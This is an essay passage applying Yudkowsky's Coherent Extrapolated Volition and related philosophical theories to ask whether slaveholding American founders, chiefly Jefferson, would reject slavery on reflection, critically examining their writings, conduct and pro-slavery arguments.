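# Would an extrapolated version of a slaveholding founder reject slavery?

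## What does it mean to extrapolate a slaveholding founder?

Some moral philosophers, and one well-known writer on artificial intelligence, have proposed that a person's real values are the ones he would hold after improvements such as more knowledge, better reasoning or a better character. The extrapolated founder is a thought experiment that applies this idea to an American political leader of the late eighteenth century who owned slaves. The question is whether he would reject slavery after the improvements these theories describe.

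Thomas Jefferson is the obvious first subject. In June 1786 he called slavery an "abominable crime" in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson’s Observations on Jean Nicolas Démeunier’s Article* and regretted that Congress had failed by a single vote to keep it out of the new western lands. By then he had owned people for twenty-two years, having inherited thirty from his father in 1764, at the age of twenty-one, according to Monticello, the museum at his Virginia plantation. Monticello's *How many people did Thomas Jefferson own?* puts the total over his life at more than six hundred, with around 130 at Monticello at any given time. His will freed five. He let two others go informally, and the rest were sold to pay his debts, according to Reason's *Jefferson's Deplorable Entanglement*.

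Perhaps six decades of conduct show what Jefferson valued, and his writings show only how he liked to think of himself. Or perhaps his writings show what he valued, and his conduct shows debt, habit and weakness. A biographer can leave this unresolved, but anyone who wants to know what Jefferson would want on reflection has to decide which values the reflection starts from, and that requires a rule for weighing what he said against what he did.

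### Decision and volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, developed one such rule for a quite different purpose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what goal to give a machine far more capable than its makers. He distrusted any short list of moral principles written by programmers, since they could be wrong and might be unable to take the list back. He proposed that the machine work out what humankind would want under better conditions of thought, and then act on that. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

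Yudkowsky's starting example is a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in a plain sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for that sense. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

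Yudkowsky describes the problem with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred is disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named A only because of a guess. And he would have named B if he had known the answer to a simple question of fact. All four descriptions fit Fred, but the first two may not fit a slaveholder. A planter could live and die content with what slavery brought him, and so may never feel the disappointment or regret that would correct him. The other two still apply, since one can ask what he was after in keeping slaves and what he would have chosen had he known more.

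In the simple case, the step from decision to volition is so short that nobody notices taking it. Longer steps need a stated procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. It takes everything known about a person's mind, plus facts the person lacks, and produces an account of what he would want. Yudkowsky warns that one could call a procedure "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and read meaning into the waving leaves. Similarly, it would be easy to replace Jefferson with a modern egalitarian of the same name and find that the result opposes slavery, but we would learn nothing about Jefferson.

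### The clauses

The 2004 definition runs through a series of conditions. Four of them describe how to improve a person.

The "knew more" condition, which applies to the boxes, replaces false beliefs with true ones and lets the choice change accordingly. Suppose, though, that Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky treats Fred's volition on this point as self-contradictory, not as a clear wish for box A. A master who refused to hear evidence about the abilities of the people he owned, yet defended slavery by citing their supposed lack of ability, would be in much the same position.

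"Thought faster" covers what a person could work out from what he already knows. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought he would find and prefer a neater method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes thinking better under this phrase. This is the condition under which a founder would follow his own declared principles to their conclusions.

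The next condition, "were more the people we wished we were", concerns character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder a man named Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but this is a rationalization, and he wants Steve dead because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That hope would deepen over the years, even after he gave up the local myths he now attaches to it. If his hatred were reduced, as he hopes, he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. The argument depends on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. If Fred were proud of his hatred instead of wishing to be rid of it, this condition would give no reason to set it aside.

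The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Real people change their minds partly by living and arguing with one another, and someone who made all his decisions alone in a padded cell would become strange. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to model this influence, both for realism and because he expects social pressure to push people toward kindness. He doesn't say who the other people are beyond "humankind". For a Virginia planter that choice might matter a great deal, because he would learn different things from fifty more years among other planters than from fifty years among the people he owned.

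A further condition is that the wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The procedure first determines which of his desires Fred would want it to count, before consulting his volition on anything else. A founder might or might not want it to count his love of liberty and exclude his interest in next year's tobacco crop.

Extrapolation has to start from the founder as he is. Asking what definition of wisdom a person would adopt if he were wiser requires some initial definition of wisdom, and Yudkowsky insists that it come from the person's own judgment. He compares the process to a climb that starts in the foothills of the current self, with no hook from above to lift the climber. So nobody may build into the procedure the assumption that a better man opposes slavery. If the extrapolated founder opposes it, something already in the real founder must have led him there.

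Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can be unclear. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they are useful.

Spread is unpredictability. If a person might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or compute, his volition about bananas shows spread. A founder's volition about slavery shows spread if small differences in what he reads first, or whom he meets, lead him to different answers.

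Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who would refuse a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't, is muddled about bananas. Jefferson may have been muddled about slavery, since he condemned it while holding slaves, but doing both might follow from some other belief he held.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Outrage alone does not put a wish at long distance, since a planter enraged by the idea of emancipation would still have understood it. Rejecting slavery was thinkable in the 1780s, so for a founder it should lie at short or medium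 distance. Other views that a reader today might expect to come with it, such as acceptance of marriage between black and white people, probably lay farther off. Yudkowsky supposes that most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from such marriages.

A man's wish to be a better person can narrow or widen the spread of his possible extrapolations. It widens the spread when he has not settled what sort of person he wants to be, because that leaves many other questions unsettled too.

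### From humankind to one man

Applying any of this to a single founder is an adaptation, because Yudkowsky says outright that CEV aims at the volition of humankind as a whole. One reason is that a procedure serving each person's volition separately must fix in advance how those volitions interact, and any mistake becomes permanent, whereas a collective procedure can always hand power back to individuals. He also thinks the collective question may be easier, since many individual details may cancel out in the aggregate. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site, limits the population to "currently existing humans", which excludes a man who died in 1826.

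The adaptation still has some support in the sources. When asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described doing it person by person, by adding knowledge to a mind, having the person think for a year, and seeing what he believes after growing up for another fifty years. The Arbital page lists three ways to improve an individual: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. The list does not include growing up together with others.

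Extrapolating one slaveholder alone is a harder test than the one CEV was designed for, which extrapolates everyone together. According to Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson*, enslaved people made up a fifth of the American population at the time of the Declaration of Independence. Under CEV their volitions would count along with everyone else's, and the strength of those volitions would matter as well as their number. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%. An extrapolation of all Americans in 1776 might therefore come out against slavery even if no slaveholder changed his mind. With one slaveholder alone, the result depends entirely on whether reflection would change his.

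Philosophers had been asking this question about individuals long before. According to an ideal advisor theory, what is good for a person is what an improved version of him would want him, as he actually is, to want. The theory refers to what the improved version would want for the actual person, in that person's position, because the two can have reason to want different things. For example, a planter who does not know the price of wheat has reason to send for a newspaper, but his fully informed double already knows the price and has no use for one. Henry Sidgwick gave a forerunner of the idea in 1874, and Peter Railton and Richard Brandt are among those who later developed detailed versions.

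Ideal advisor theories closely resemble CEV but serve a different purpose. They define what is good for a person, so one clear case where such a theory gives the wrong answer counts heavily against it. CEV is a method for finding out what to do, and a method can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Yudkowsky writes that a CEV would have "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. If one founder, fully improved, still wanted his slaves, an ideal advisor theorist would have to accept the unpleasant conclusion that keeping them was good for him, though this would leave open whether he acted rightly. A defender of CEV could treat him as one bad result among millions. He would be a more serious problem for someone who also accepts the theory of "right" that Arbital pairs with CEV, on which the word refers to what the speaker's own idealized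 self would want.

A third idea is reflective equilibrium, a method of reflection named by John Rawls. *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a person working back and forth between his judgments about particular cases, the principles he thinks govern them and the theoretical considerations behind both, revising any of them as needed until they fit together in reflective equilibrium. The result depends heavily on which beliefs he starts with. On one permissive view the entry sets out, he starts with every opinion he holds, both common-sense and philosophical. A founder who began this way would include both "all men are created equal" and whatever he felt about owning people, and the method by itself does not settle which of the two he must revise.

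### Why slavery is the test

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wants the procedure to capture moral growth and to find moral errors before people otherwise would. He imagines people looking back with a "gasp of horrified realization" at some common present-day practice that, "like slavery", had seemed to them normal and harmless. His guesses at what the practice might be include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

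We can't check that hope against errors nobody has noticed yet, but we can check it, at least in thought, against an old one. Arbital has a similar thought experiment about the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. The question is what they could have asked for instead that would not have ruined the future by later standards. A founder is a better subject in one respect, because he left letters, account books and a will, and his beliefs about slavery are documented in some detail.

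A real founder's reaction to the modern world doesn't settle what his extrapolated self would think, because he would be judging it after only a glimpse, without the learning and argument that might have led him to accept it. Yudkowsky imagines America in 1800 being shown America in 2000. Some abolitionists are glad and others have second thoughts, while many whites are appalled that federal law imposes on every state an answer to the question of whether black people are people. He takes such horror as a reason to doubt that the past should have a veto over the future.

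The essay uses slavery as an example of a wrong that seemed normal and harmless, but some founders did not see it that way. Jefferson had already felt horror at it, or at least had written that he did, and he went on owning people for forty more years. A procedure that exposes hidden wrongs would have told him little. Something other than ignorance of the wrong kept him a slaveholder, and the question "would he reject slavery?" is too coarse to identify it.

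### Three verdicts

To reject slavery can mean any of three things:

- he judges that slavery is wrong;
- he wants it abolished;
- he frees the people he himself holds.

Jefferson shows how far apart these verdicts can be. His phrase "abominable crime" expresses the first, and he gave the second repeatedly. In a 1788 letter that Monticello reproduces, he claimed that "nobody wishes more ardently" for an end to both the slave trade and slavery. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Thomas Cooper*, dated 10 September 1814, he wrote that there was "nothing I would not sacrifice to a practicable plan" of abolition, though the word "practicable" leaves him a good deal of room. Sixteen days earlier, in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Coles*, he had advised against the third. He thought that until more could be done for the people whom fortune had put in their hands, owners should feed and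 clothe them well, protect them from ill usage, ask only reasonable labor of them, and not let their own distaste for slavery lead them to give these people up.

The gap between the second verdict and the third could have more than one cause, and each would need a different correction. According to Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery*, Jefferson's stated reason was that slaveowners had to consent to emancipation together, and that it went against the principles of the Revolution for only a few planters to free their slaves. His conduct would look the same whether or not this was his real reason. If it was, better information or longer thought might remove it. If it hid his concern for his debts and comfort, he was like Fred with Steve, giving a public-spirited reason for something he wanted on other grounds, and the correction would have to come from the kind of man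 he wished to be.

A founder might also free his own slaves, out of affection or to ease his conscience before death, without wanting the law to interfere with his neighbors' slaveholding. Or he might want slavery ended because he thought it bad for white farmers, without ever judging it a wrong to the enslaved.

Jefferson gave the first two verdicts but, with a handful of exceptions, not the third. Washington gave the third with a delay. His *Last Will and Testament*, dated July 1799, directed that the slaves he held in his own right go free when his wife died. Mount Vernon, the museum at his estate, counts 317 enslaved people there, including 153 who belonged to the estate of his wife's first husband and whom he had no legal power to free. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina defended slavery at the Constitutional Convention on 22 August 1787. According to Madison's notes in *The Debates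 in the Federal Convention of 1787*, he argued that if slavery was wrong it was "justified by the example of all the world", and added that as a citizen of his state he would vote to stop importing slaves.

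## What did slaveholding founders say about slavery?

Some founders who owned slaves condemned slavery, and others defended it. Patrick Henry condemned it in a letter in which he also admitted that he had no excuse for keeping his own slaves. An extrapolation has to start from one particular man's values, and his own words are the natural place to look for them.

### Jefferson's condemnations

Jefferson's early attacks were mostly on the slave trade. In a 1774 pamphlet on colonial rights, he wrote that abolition was "the great object of desire" in the colonies, but that they first had to stop further slave imports from Africa. The king, he said, kept vetoing their attempts. The historian William Cohen, in *Thomas Jefferson and the Problem of Slavery* (1969), points out that Jefferson blamed the British government and did not criticize the Virginians who kept the system going.

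Jefferson's draft of the Declaration of Independence accused George III of waging "cruel war against human nature itself" by violating the "most sacred rights of life and liberty" of a distant people, and of protecting a market in which MEN (his capitals) were bought and sold. Congress cut the passage. Jefferson later explained that it did so "in complaisance to South Carolina and Georgia", which wanted to go on importing slaves. He believed some northerners also "felt a little tender" on the subject, because their own people had shipped slaves to others (American Social History Project, *Thomas Jefferson Decries Slavery in a Draft of the Declaration of Independence*).

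Cohen takes the word "rights" in this passage as proof that Jefferson's "unalienable Rights" belonged to black people too. That seems correct, so an extrapolation would not have to supply him with a new principle. But America in Class' *where MEN should be bought & sold* notes that Jefferson also accused the king of encouraging slaves to rise against their masters. He was charging the king with taking these people's liberty and, a few lines later, with helping them to get it back. About two years before he denounced the slave trade in this passage, Jefferson had acquired 135 people from the estate of his father-in-law, John Wayles, who had dealt in slaves.

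Jefferson condemns slavery most fully in *Query XVIII*, a chapter of *Notes on the State of Virginia*. He describes "unremitting despotism" by the master and "degrading submissions" by the slave, and says the master's children learn tyranny by watching. He also argues that slavery makes white people stop working, because in a warm climate nobody will labor who can make another man labor for him. He trembles for his country "when I reflect that God is just", and thinks it possible that masters and slaves will one day change places. He writes that God's nature would not allow him to side with the masters if the two fought. He ends by hoping for a total emancipation "with the consent of the masters, rather than by their extirpation".

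Reflection would not affect all of these reasons in the same way. Bad manners in planters' children and idleness in planters harm the owners, so a planter who became convinced that his own family had escaped them would lose that part of his objection. Paul Finkelman (1994), in *Thomas Jefferson and Antislavery*, thinks Jefferson had few objections beyond such harms to owners. He reads the chapter as concern for white people, and he observes that it tells a raging master to control his temper while his child is in the room but does not suggest that he free anyone.

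Finkelman is right about the remedy, but he gives too little weight to some later lines of the same chapter. There Jefferson condemns any statesman who lets "one half the citizens" trample on "the rights of the other", and says that a slave must prefer any country to the one where he is "born to live and labour for another". If Jefferson had cared only about white manners, he would have had no reason to call slaves citizens with rights. So his starting values include the belief that slavery wrongs the enslaved, even though more of the chapter is about its effects on their owners.

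### His record as a lawmaker

Jefferson's defenders can also point to his attempts to act against slavery. Liberty Fund (2025) lists private legal aid, legislative efforts, an emancipation amendment, a new state constitution, the *Notes* and a late plan for freedom through tenant farming. Some of the legislative items appear more modest on closer examination.

Virginia banned the import of slaves in 1778. Monticello credits Jefferson with drafting the law. Cohen found no evidence that he took a direct part in getting it passed, although the editors of Jefferson's papers believe the bill was probably his.

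In the same period, Jefferson was rewriting Virginia's slave code. In *Autobiography, Excerpts on Slavery*, written in 1821, he called his bill "a mere digest of the existing laws", but Cohen shows that it also added to them. The bill required freed people to leave the state within a year, along with any white woman who had a child by a black man. Anyone who stayed would be "out of the protection of the laws", which Cohen takes to mean that a neighbor could have re-enslaved or even killed them. The legislature left these provisions out.

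The emancipation amendment was supposed to accompany this code, freeing everyone born after a certain day and deporting them at a suitable age. Jefferson wrote in his autobiography that he and his colleagues held it back because "the public mind would not yet bear the proposition". According to Cohen, Jefferson's own statement is the only evidence that the amendment existed, and Jefferson did nothing to prepare the public for it. Finkelman goes further, writing that others had drawn up the plan and that Jefferson, as committee chairman, refused to let the legislature consider it.

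Jefferson's proposal in the Ordinance of 1784 to keep slavery out of the western lands is better evidence, because he put it before a public body in plain terms. It failed by a single vote. Cohen calls it the most important antislavery act of Jefferson's career, but adds that the ban would only have begun in 1800, and that sixteen years of legal slaveholding would probably have given settlers time to get it repealed.

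After 1784 Jefferson confined his opposition to private letters, most of them to people who already agreed with him. When an antislavery writer asked him to endorse a tract in 1805, Jefferson did not reply directly. He wrote to a friend that he had "most carefully avoided every public act or manifestation on that subject". Monticello's description of him as "publicly a consistent opponent of slavery" throughout his life is hard to reconcile with that letter.

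### Jefferson as a master

Cohen's figures from the plantation records show no sign that Jefferson was reducing his involvement in slavery. Jefferson owned 187 people in 1774, 204 in 1783 and 267 in 1822. The number dropped in the 1790s only because he sold more than fifty to pay debts. In 1805, the year of the letter about the tract, he was trying to buy "young and able negro men". In 1819 he told his manager that a woman who raised a child every two years was more profitable than the best man in the fields, and that in this "providence has made our interests and our duties coincide perfectly".

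Jame Hubbard, who worked in Jefferson's nail factory, ran away in 1805 and again about five years later. Jefferson sent a man after him and offered a bonus of twenty-five dollars for a second attempt. When Hubbard was brought back in irons, Jefferson had him "severely flogged in the presence of his old companions." Hubbard soon disappeared again.

Another episode shows how much Jefferson's statements could depend on the reader. About thirty of his slaves left with the British army in 1781. In 1788 he wrote to William Gordon, an Englishman who had sided with the Americans, that the British general Cornwallis had "carried off" these people. He added that if Cornwallis had done it to free them, "he would have done right". But they had left by choice, and in his Farm Book, which he kept for himself, Jefferson had written notes such as "fled to the enemy and died" and "joined the enemy" beside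 their names. He paid people to catch runaways both before and after he wrote to Gordon.

From 1782, Virginia law allowed masters such as Jefferson to free their slaves by private act. Cohen identifies two men whom Jefferson freed this way during his lifetime, one of whom paid £60 for his freedom.

### Henry, Mason and Madison

Patrick Henry, the Virginia orator and later governor, left a much simpler record. In January 1773 a Quaker named Robert Pleasants sent him a book against the slave trade, and Henry's reply survives as *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*. Slavery, he wrote, is "repugnant to humanity", inconsistent with the Bible and destructive to liberty. He then turned to himself:

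> Would any one believe that I am Master of Slaves of my own purchase!

Patrick Henry had bought his slaves, so he could not excuse himself by saying he had inherited them. He explained that he kept them because of "the general inconvenience of living without them", and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." Milestone Documents' *Letter to Robert Pleasants, a Quaker, Concerning Slavery* describes him less kindly, as unwilling to make the financial sacrifice.

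Henry's letter is unusually useful because he says which part of himself he endorses. He calls his conduct "culpable", affirms the "excellence & rectitude" of virtue's precepts, and laments that he does not conform to them. The first step in Yudkowsky's procedure is to determine which of their desires a person would want counted. Henry comes close to saying that he would count his desire to follow those precepts and leave out his desire for the convenience of owning slaves. Jefferson, by contrast, never mentions in *Query XVIII* that he owns slaves.

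Henry's confession can also be read less favorably, because it may have been easy to make if he had already decided that nothing would follow from it. He expected that "a time will come" for abolition, and until then he proposed treating slaves leniently and handing down to the next generation "together with our Slaves, a pity for their unhappy Lot". He called lenity the furthest advance toward justice that his generation could make if it could not bring abolition about. The confession is still evidence of what he believed, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his guilt in a private letter.

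George Mason of Virginia, who enslaved hundreds of people, condemned slavery at the Constitutional Convention on 22 August 1787. According to Madison's notes, which House Divided reproduces, Mason argued that slavery discourages manufactures, makes poor whites despise work, and keeps white immigrants away. He also said that "every master of slaves is born a petty tyrant" and that Providence punishes nations for their sins. In these arguments he did not mention any right of the enslaved, although his references to tyranny and national sin imply that someone was wronged.

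Two delegates' replies to Mason bear on his motives. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that if the question was moral, the Convention should go further and free the slaves already in the country. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina said that Virginia had more slaves than it wanted and would profit from a ban on imports because its slaves would rise in value. An owner could therefore sincerely oppose importing slaves without objecting to slavery, or could oppose it because he had slaves to sell.

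James Madison enslaved more than a hundred people, and according to his own notes he made two antislavery comments in a single session that August. The Quill Project's *25 August* reports the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's suggestion that he may have changed or added them afterwards, probably in 1789. If he did, they show what he wanted readers to think he had said, which is some evidence of his values but not of what he was willing to say in front of delegates from South Carolina.

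### The defenders

Charles Pinckney, who enslaved over a hundred people, spoke shortly after Mason. He is often confused in records with General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney. The transcription titled *Charles Cotesworth Pinckney Speech in the Philadelphia Convention, 22 August 1787* attributes both men's speeches to the general, but Madison distinguished "Mr." from "General" Pinckney, and the National Park Service's *August 22, 1787* attributes the defense of slavery to Mr. Pinckney.

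His argument was an appeal to precedent. Greece and Rome had slaves, France, England and Holland had sanctioned slavery in modern times, and "in all ages one half of mankind have been slaves". He began with "If slavery be wrong", so he neither called it right nor conceded that it was wrong. Anyone extrapolating his views would have to find out whether he believed that common practice justifies a thing or only found the argument convenient. He was bargaining at the time, telling the delegates that the southern states would probably stop importing slaves if left alone, and that an attempt to take the right away would produce serious objections to the Constitution. James Wilson of Pennsylvania replied that states about to give up the trade would hardly refuse to join the Union over a ban on it. Later the same day General Pinckney admitted that he did not expect South Carolina to stop importing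 slaves for any length of time.

In January 1788, Rawlins Lowndes defended the slave trade when South Carolina's legislature debated the Constitution. In *Speech in the South Carolina House of Representatives*, he said that the trade could be justified on "the principles of religion, humanity, and justice", because it moved human beings "from a bad country to a better". An abolitionist would have named the same principles, but Lowndes reached the opposite conclusion by adding an empirical claim that the trade benefited the people it carried.

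The claim was probably not his real reason. In the same speech he said he greatly approved of a state law suspending the trade for three years, which is hard to reconcile with believing that each voyage was an act of humanity. He also called slaves "our wealth, our only natural resource". General Pinckney's reply the next day, recorded in the University of Chicago Press' *Debate in South Carolina House of Representatives*, did not appeal to humanity. He said that without slaves the state would become "a desert waste", and he assured the house that the federal government could never emancipate them under the new Constitution.

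The Virginia petitions show what less famous men thought. A 1782 act of the legislature had made it easier for owners to free their slaves, and by the middle of the decade Methodists were discussing gradually freeing all slaves. Opponents responded with petitions, and PBS's *Pro-slavery petitions in Virginia* counts 1,244 signatures on them in 1784 and 1785. One text circulated in several counties in November 1785. The American Social History Project's *Virginians Petition to Prevent the Emancipation of Slaves* gives 223 signers in Mecklenburg, 22 in Amelia and 54 in Pittsylvania. The Digital Library on American Slavery lists a Pittsylvania petition with slightly different wording and 144 signers, so that county may have sent more than one.

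The signers based their main argument on the Revolution. Petitioners in Amelia County wrote that Parliament had claimed a right to dispose of the colonists' property without their consent, and that they had "waded through Seas of Blood" to make that property secure. Slaves were a very important part of that property, they reasoned, so a legislature that freed slaves would repeat Parliament's offense. Virginia Tech's *Petition From Amelia County, Virginia* has the full text. In Lunenburg County, 161 petitioners wrote that they had "sealed with our Blood" their title to every kind of property, and appealed to Virginia's bill of rights, according to excerpts on PBS.

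The Amelia signers also argued from Scripture. They cited Leviticus, which allowed the Israelites to buy bondmen from the nations around them and leave them to their children, and Paul, who told every man to remain in the calling in which God had found him. They predicted that emancipation would bring poverty to free citizens, famine and death to black infants and the old, bankruptcy to the state, and murder and rape by freed slaves.

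The petitioners ended by asking the legislature to repeal the act of 1782. This fits badly with their main argument, because the act forced nobody to free anyone. It let an owner free people the law called his property, and the petitioners wanted to take that power away from their neighbors. Either they held the principle of property less firmly than they said, or they valued something else more, perhaps safety or white control.

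Still, the argument was not wholly a pretext. Jefferson wrote in 1774 that the colonies desired abolition. A decade later, more than a thousand Virginians said they had fought a war for the right to their slaves. Both sides drew on the Revolution, so anyone who extrapolates from "the principles of 1776" has to specify whose version they mean.

### Which Jefferson goes in?

The founders who defended slavery acted consistently with what they said, and for Henry we have his own instructions. Historians disagree about Jefferson, and specifically about the things we would need to know to extrapolate his views.

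Older biographers generally took Jefferson at his word. As Cohen describes their view, he was born into a system he hated, could not in good conscience abandon the people in his care, and made the best of it by being a kind master. On this view, extrapolation would start from his stated beliefs and attribute his conduct to his circumstances. It would change little, since he already rejected slavery and only needed a way out.

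Cohen starts from Jefferson's conduct. He argues that Jefferson's libertarian views on slavery were "mere intellectual abstractions", especially after 1785, while his belief that black people were inferior matched his behavior. Jefferson's wealth, status and political position all depended on slavery, and in Cohen's judgment he never actively proposed a plan that would have put them at risk. On this reading, Jefferson would begin reflecting with a desire to keep Monticello and some principles that had little influence on him, and he might well drop the principles if he had to make the two consistent.

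Finkelman holds Jefferson to his own words against slavery and judges from his conduct how much he meant them. He compares this conduct with how Jefferson acted on other things he hated. Jefferson hated British rule and helped start a revolution, hated religious intolerance and wrote a bill against it, and hated ignorance and proposed public schools, although he doubted that the legislature would agree. Next to these, Finkelman finds his hatred of slavery "peculiarly cramped". The comparison works because it doesn't rely on modern standards. The schools are its strongest example, since they show that the prospect of defeat did not always stop Jefferson. Washington's will also shows that another planter-president could choose differently.

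In *Thomas Jefferson's Ethics and the Politics of Human Progress*, Ari Helo argues that Jefferson's words and conduct do not conflict very much. He says Jefferson believed in moral progress but thought it lasted only when a people adopted it together, through politics. "No individual could achieve it alone," Helo writes. A planter who freed his own slaves would not have changed the law or his neighbors. In a later article, *Thomas Jefferson and Politics* (2023), Helo adds that Jefferson refused to be "a lonely crusader" who used up his political influence on a fight he would lose.

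Liberty Fund's *Intentions, Context, and Principles* makes a similar argument, drawing on the historian Peter Onuf's work on Jefferson's idea of nationhood. It treats Jefferson's insistence on the owners' consent as a republican principle and argues that "by his own lights" he "kept the faith". It doesn't excuse the results, and argues that he also "aided and abetted a hardening regime of racial hierarchy". It gives little weight to the draft Declaration's attack on the king, which it reads as mainly an argument for the rights of the colonies.

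If this view is right, the extrapolation starts from both Jefferson's words and his conduct, linked by a principle about consent. The extrapolated Jefferson could then judge slavery wrong, want it abolished, and still keep his slaves until the other owners agreed, including the men who signed the petitions. The principle would not require the consent of the enslaved.

The consent principle explains why Jefferson would not free his slaves one by one and the hope at the end of *Query XVIII*, but not why he went on buying people or had Hubbard flogged. His silence is even harder to reconcile with the principle. Someone who thinks abolition must wait for public consent has a strong reason to try to win that consent, but Jefferson avoided the subject in public for forty years. Helo answers that a good politician is patient and hides his plans. That may explain Jefferson's silence while he held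 or wanted office, but he left the presidency in 1809 and lived until 1826.

Cohen's phrase goes too far in the other direction. The Ordinance of 1784 was a real measure that nearly passed, and Cohen himself ranks it high. The fairest account of Jefferson's views to extrapolate from is probably mixed: a sincere belief that slavery wronged the enslaved, a real but convenient commitment to obtaining the owners' consent, and a stronger wish to keep the life that slavery paid for. A procedure that uses everything known about a mind would have to include all three and then determine whether Jefferson, like Henry, would have disowned the wish to keep that life.

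| Founder | Professed principle | Conduct | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | Slavery violates natural rights | Held, bought and sold people all his adult life; freed very few | Owners must consent to emancipation together |
| Patrick Henry | Slavery is repugnant to humanity and religion | Kept slaves he had bought | "General inconvenience of living without them" |
| George Mason | Slavery makes masters tyrants and harms the country | Held hundreds; urged a federal power to stop its increase | None offered in the debate |
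| Charles Pinckney | If wrong, slavery is justified by universal practice | Held over a hundred; opposed a federal ban on imports | Precedent, and the risk to the Constitution |
| Rawlins Lowndes | The slave trade serves religion, humanity and justice | Defended the trade in the legislature | Africans gain by the move; the state's wealth depends on them |

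## Which of their reasons would better information remove?

Yudkowsky's "knew more" condition corrects only a man's beliefs, so it can change a founder's mind about slavery only where his reasons depend on factual claims. Someone could check a planter's claim that freed slaves would starve, but information will not correct a planter who says he would rather keep his income than free anyone, because that is a preference.

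Most of the founders' reasons mix the two. Jefferson gave his at greatest length in *Query XIV*, the chapter on law in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, where he explained why he thought freed slaves would have to leave the country. He returned to the subject in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes (April 22, 1820)*, written to a Maine politician just after Congress had agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state.

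| Reason | What it states as fact | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Inferiority (Jefferson) | Black people have less reason and imagination by nature | A republic of equally capable citizens |
| War (Jefferson) | Freed people and whites would fight until one side was destroyed | White safety, even at the cost of justice |
| Colonization (Jefferson) | The country could afford to send freed people abroad | Keeping the races from mixing |
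| Diffusion (Jefferson) | Slaves spread over more land would be happier and sooner free | Each state's right to decide for itself |
| Precedent (Charles Pinckney) | Most great nations have had slaves | Doing as most nations do |
| Economic need (General Pinckney) | South Carolina would be a desert without slaves | The state's prosperity |

### The suspicion of inferiority

In *Query XIV* Jefferson judged black people equal to whites in memory, "much inferior" in reason, and "dull, tasteless, and anomalous" in imagination. He thought hardly any of them could follow Euclid's geometry. He knew that few of them had any schooling and said this called for great allowances. But he argued that their condition could not explain everything, because Roman masters had been crueler and some of their slaves, such as Epictetus and Terence, still became famous writers. The comparison is weak because, as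 he mentioned himself, Romans often employed slaves as tutors to their children, while Virginians mostly put theirs to work in the fields.

Jefferson called his theory that black people were intellectually inferior "a suspicion only", and it was false. Correcting it would not change his verdict that slavery is wrong, because that verdict did not depend on it. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, a February 1809 letter thanking a French bishop for a book on the literature of black writers, he wrote, "Whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights." He added that Isaac Newton's superior mind did not make him lord of other people's persons or property.

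Jefferson had this thought before 1809. In *Query XIV*, not long after his remarks on Euclid, he asked whether a slave might "justifiably take a little from one, who has taken all from him". The question presupposes that the master has robbed the slave, regardless of the slave's intellectual ability.

*Thomas Jefferson and the Intellectual Origins of American Herrenvolk Democracy* (Gorup, 2016) argues that Jefferson used the theory of inferiority to explain why freed people could not stay, not to defend slavery. He wanted a republic whose citizens governed together as equals, and it had no room for people who were free but unequal. On this reading, inferiority became a problem for him only at the point of emancipation. The theory still helped indirectly to keep slavery going, because Jefferson would not support emancipation without removal, and removal was so expensive that he could always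 find a reason to wait.

Correcting the belief would therefore first affect Jefferson's views on colonization and citizenship. Gorup quotes an 1816 letter in which Jefferson defined a republic as a society where every member "of mature and sound mind" has an equal right to take part. If he knew that black Virginians fitted that description, he would have to admit them or change the definition. He might change the definition, since equal ability was not always enough for him. He kept women out of politics as dependents of the men who headed their households.

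In *Query XIV*, Jefferson wrote that the "difference of colour, and perhaps of faculty" was an obstacle to emancipation. The "perhaps" applies only to faculty, so even if better information removed his suspicion about faculty, he could still object on the basis of color.

### Banneker's almanac

Jefferson had a chance to correct this belief when Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer in Maryland, sent him an almanac he had calculated himself. In the accompanying *Letter from Benjamin Banneker to Thomas Jefferson (August 19, 1791)*, Banneker asked for his help against the "absurd and false ideas" that most people held about black people.

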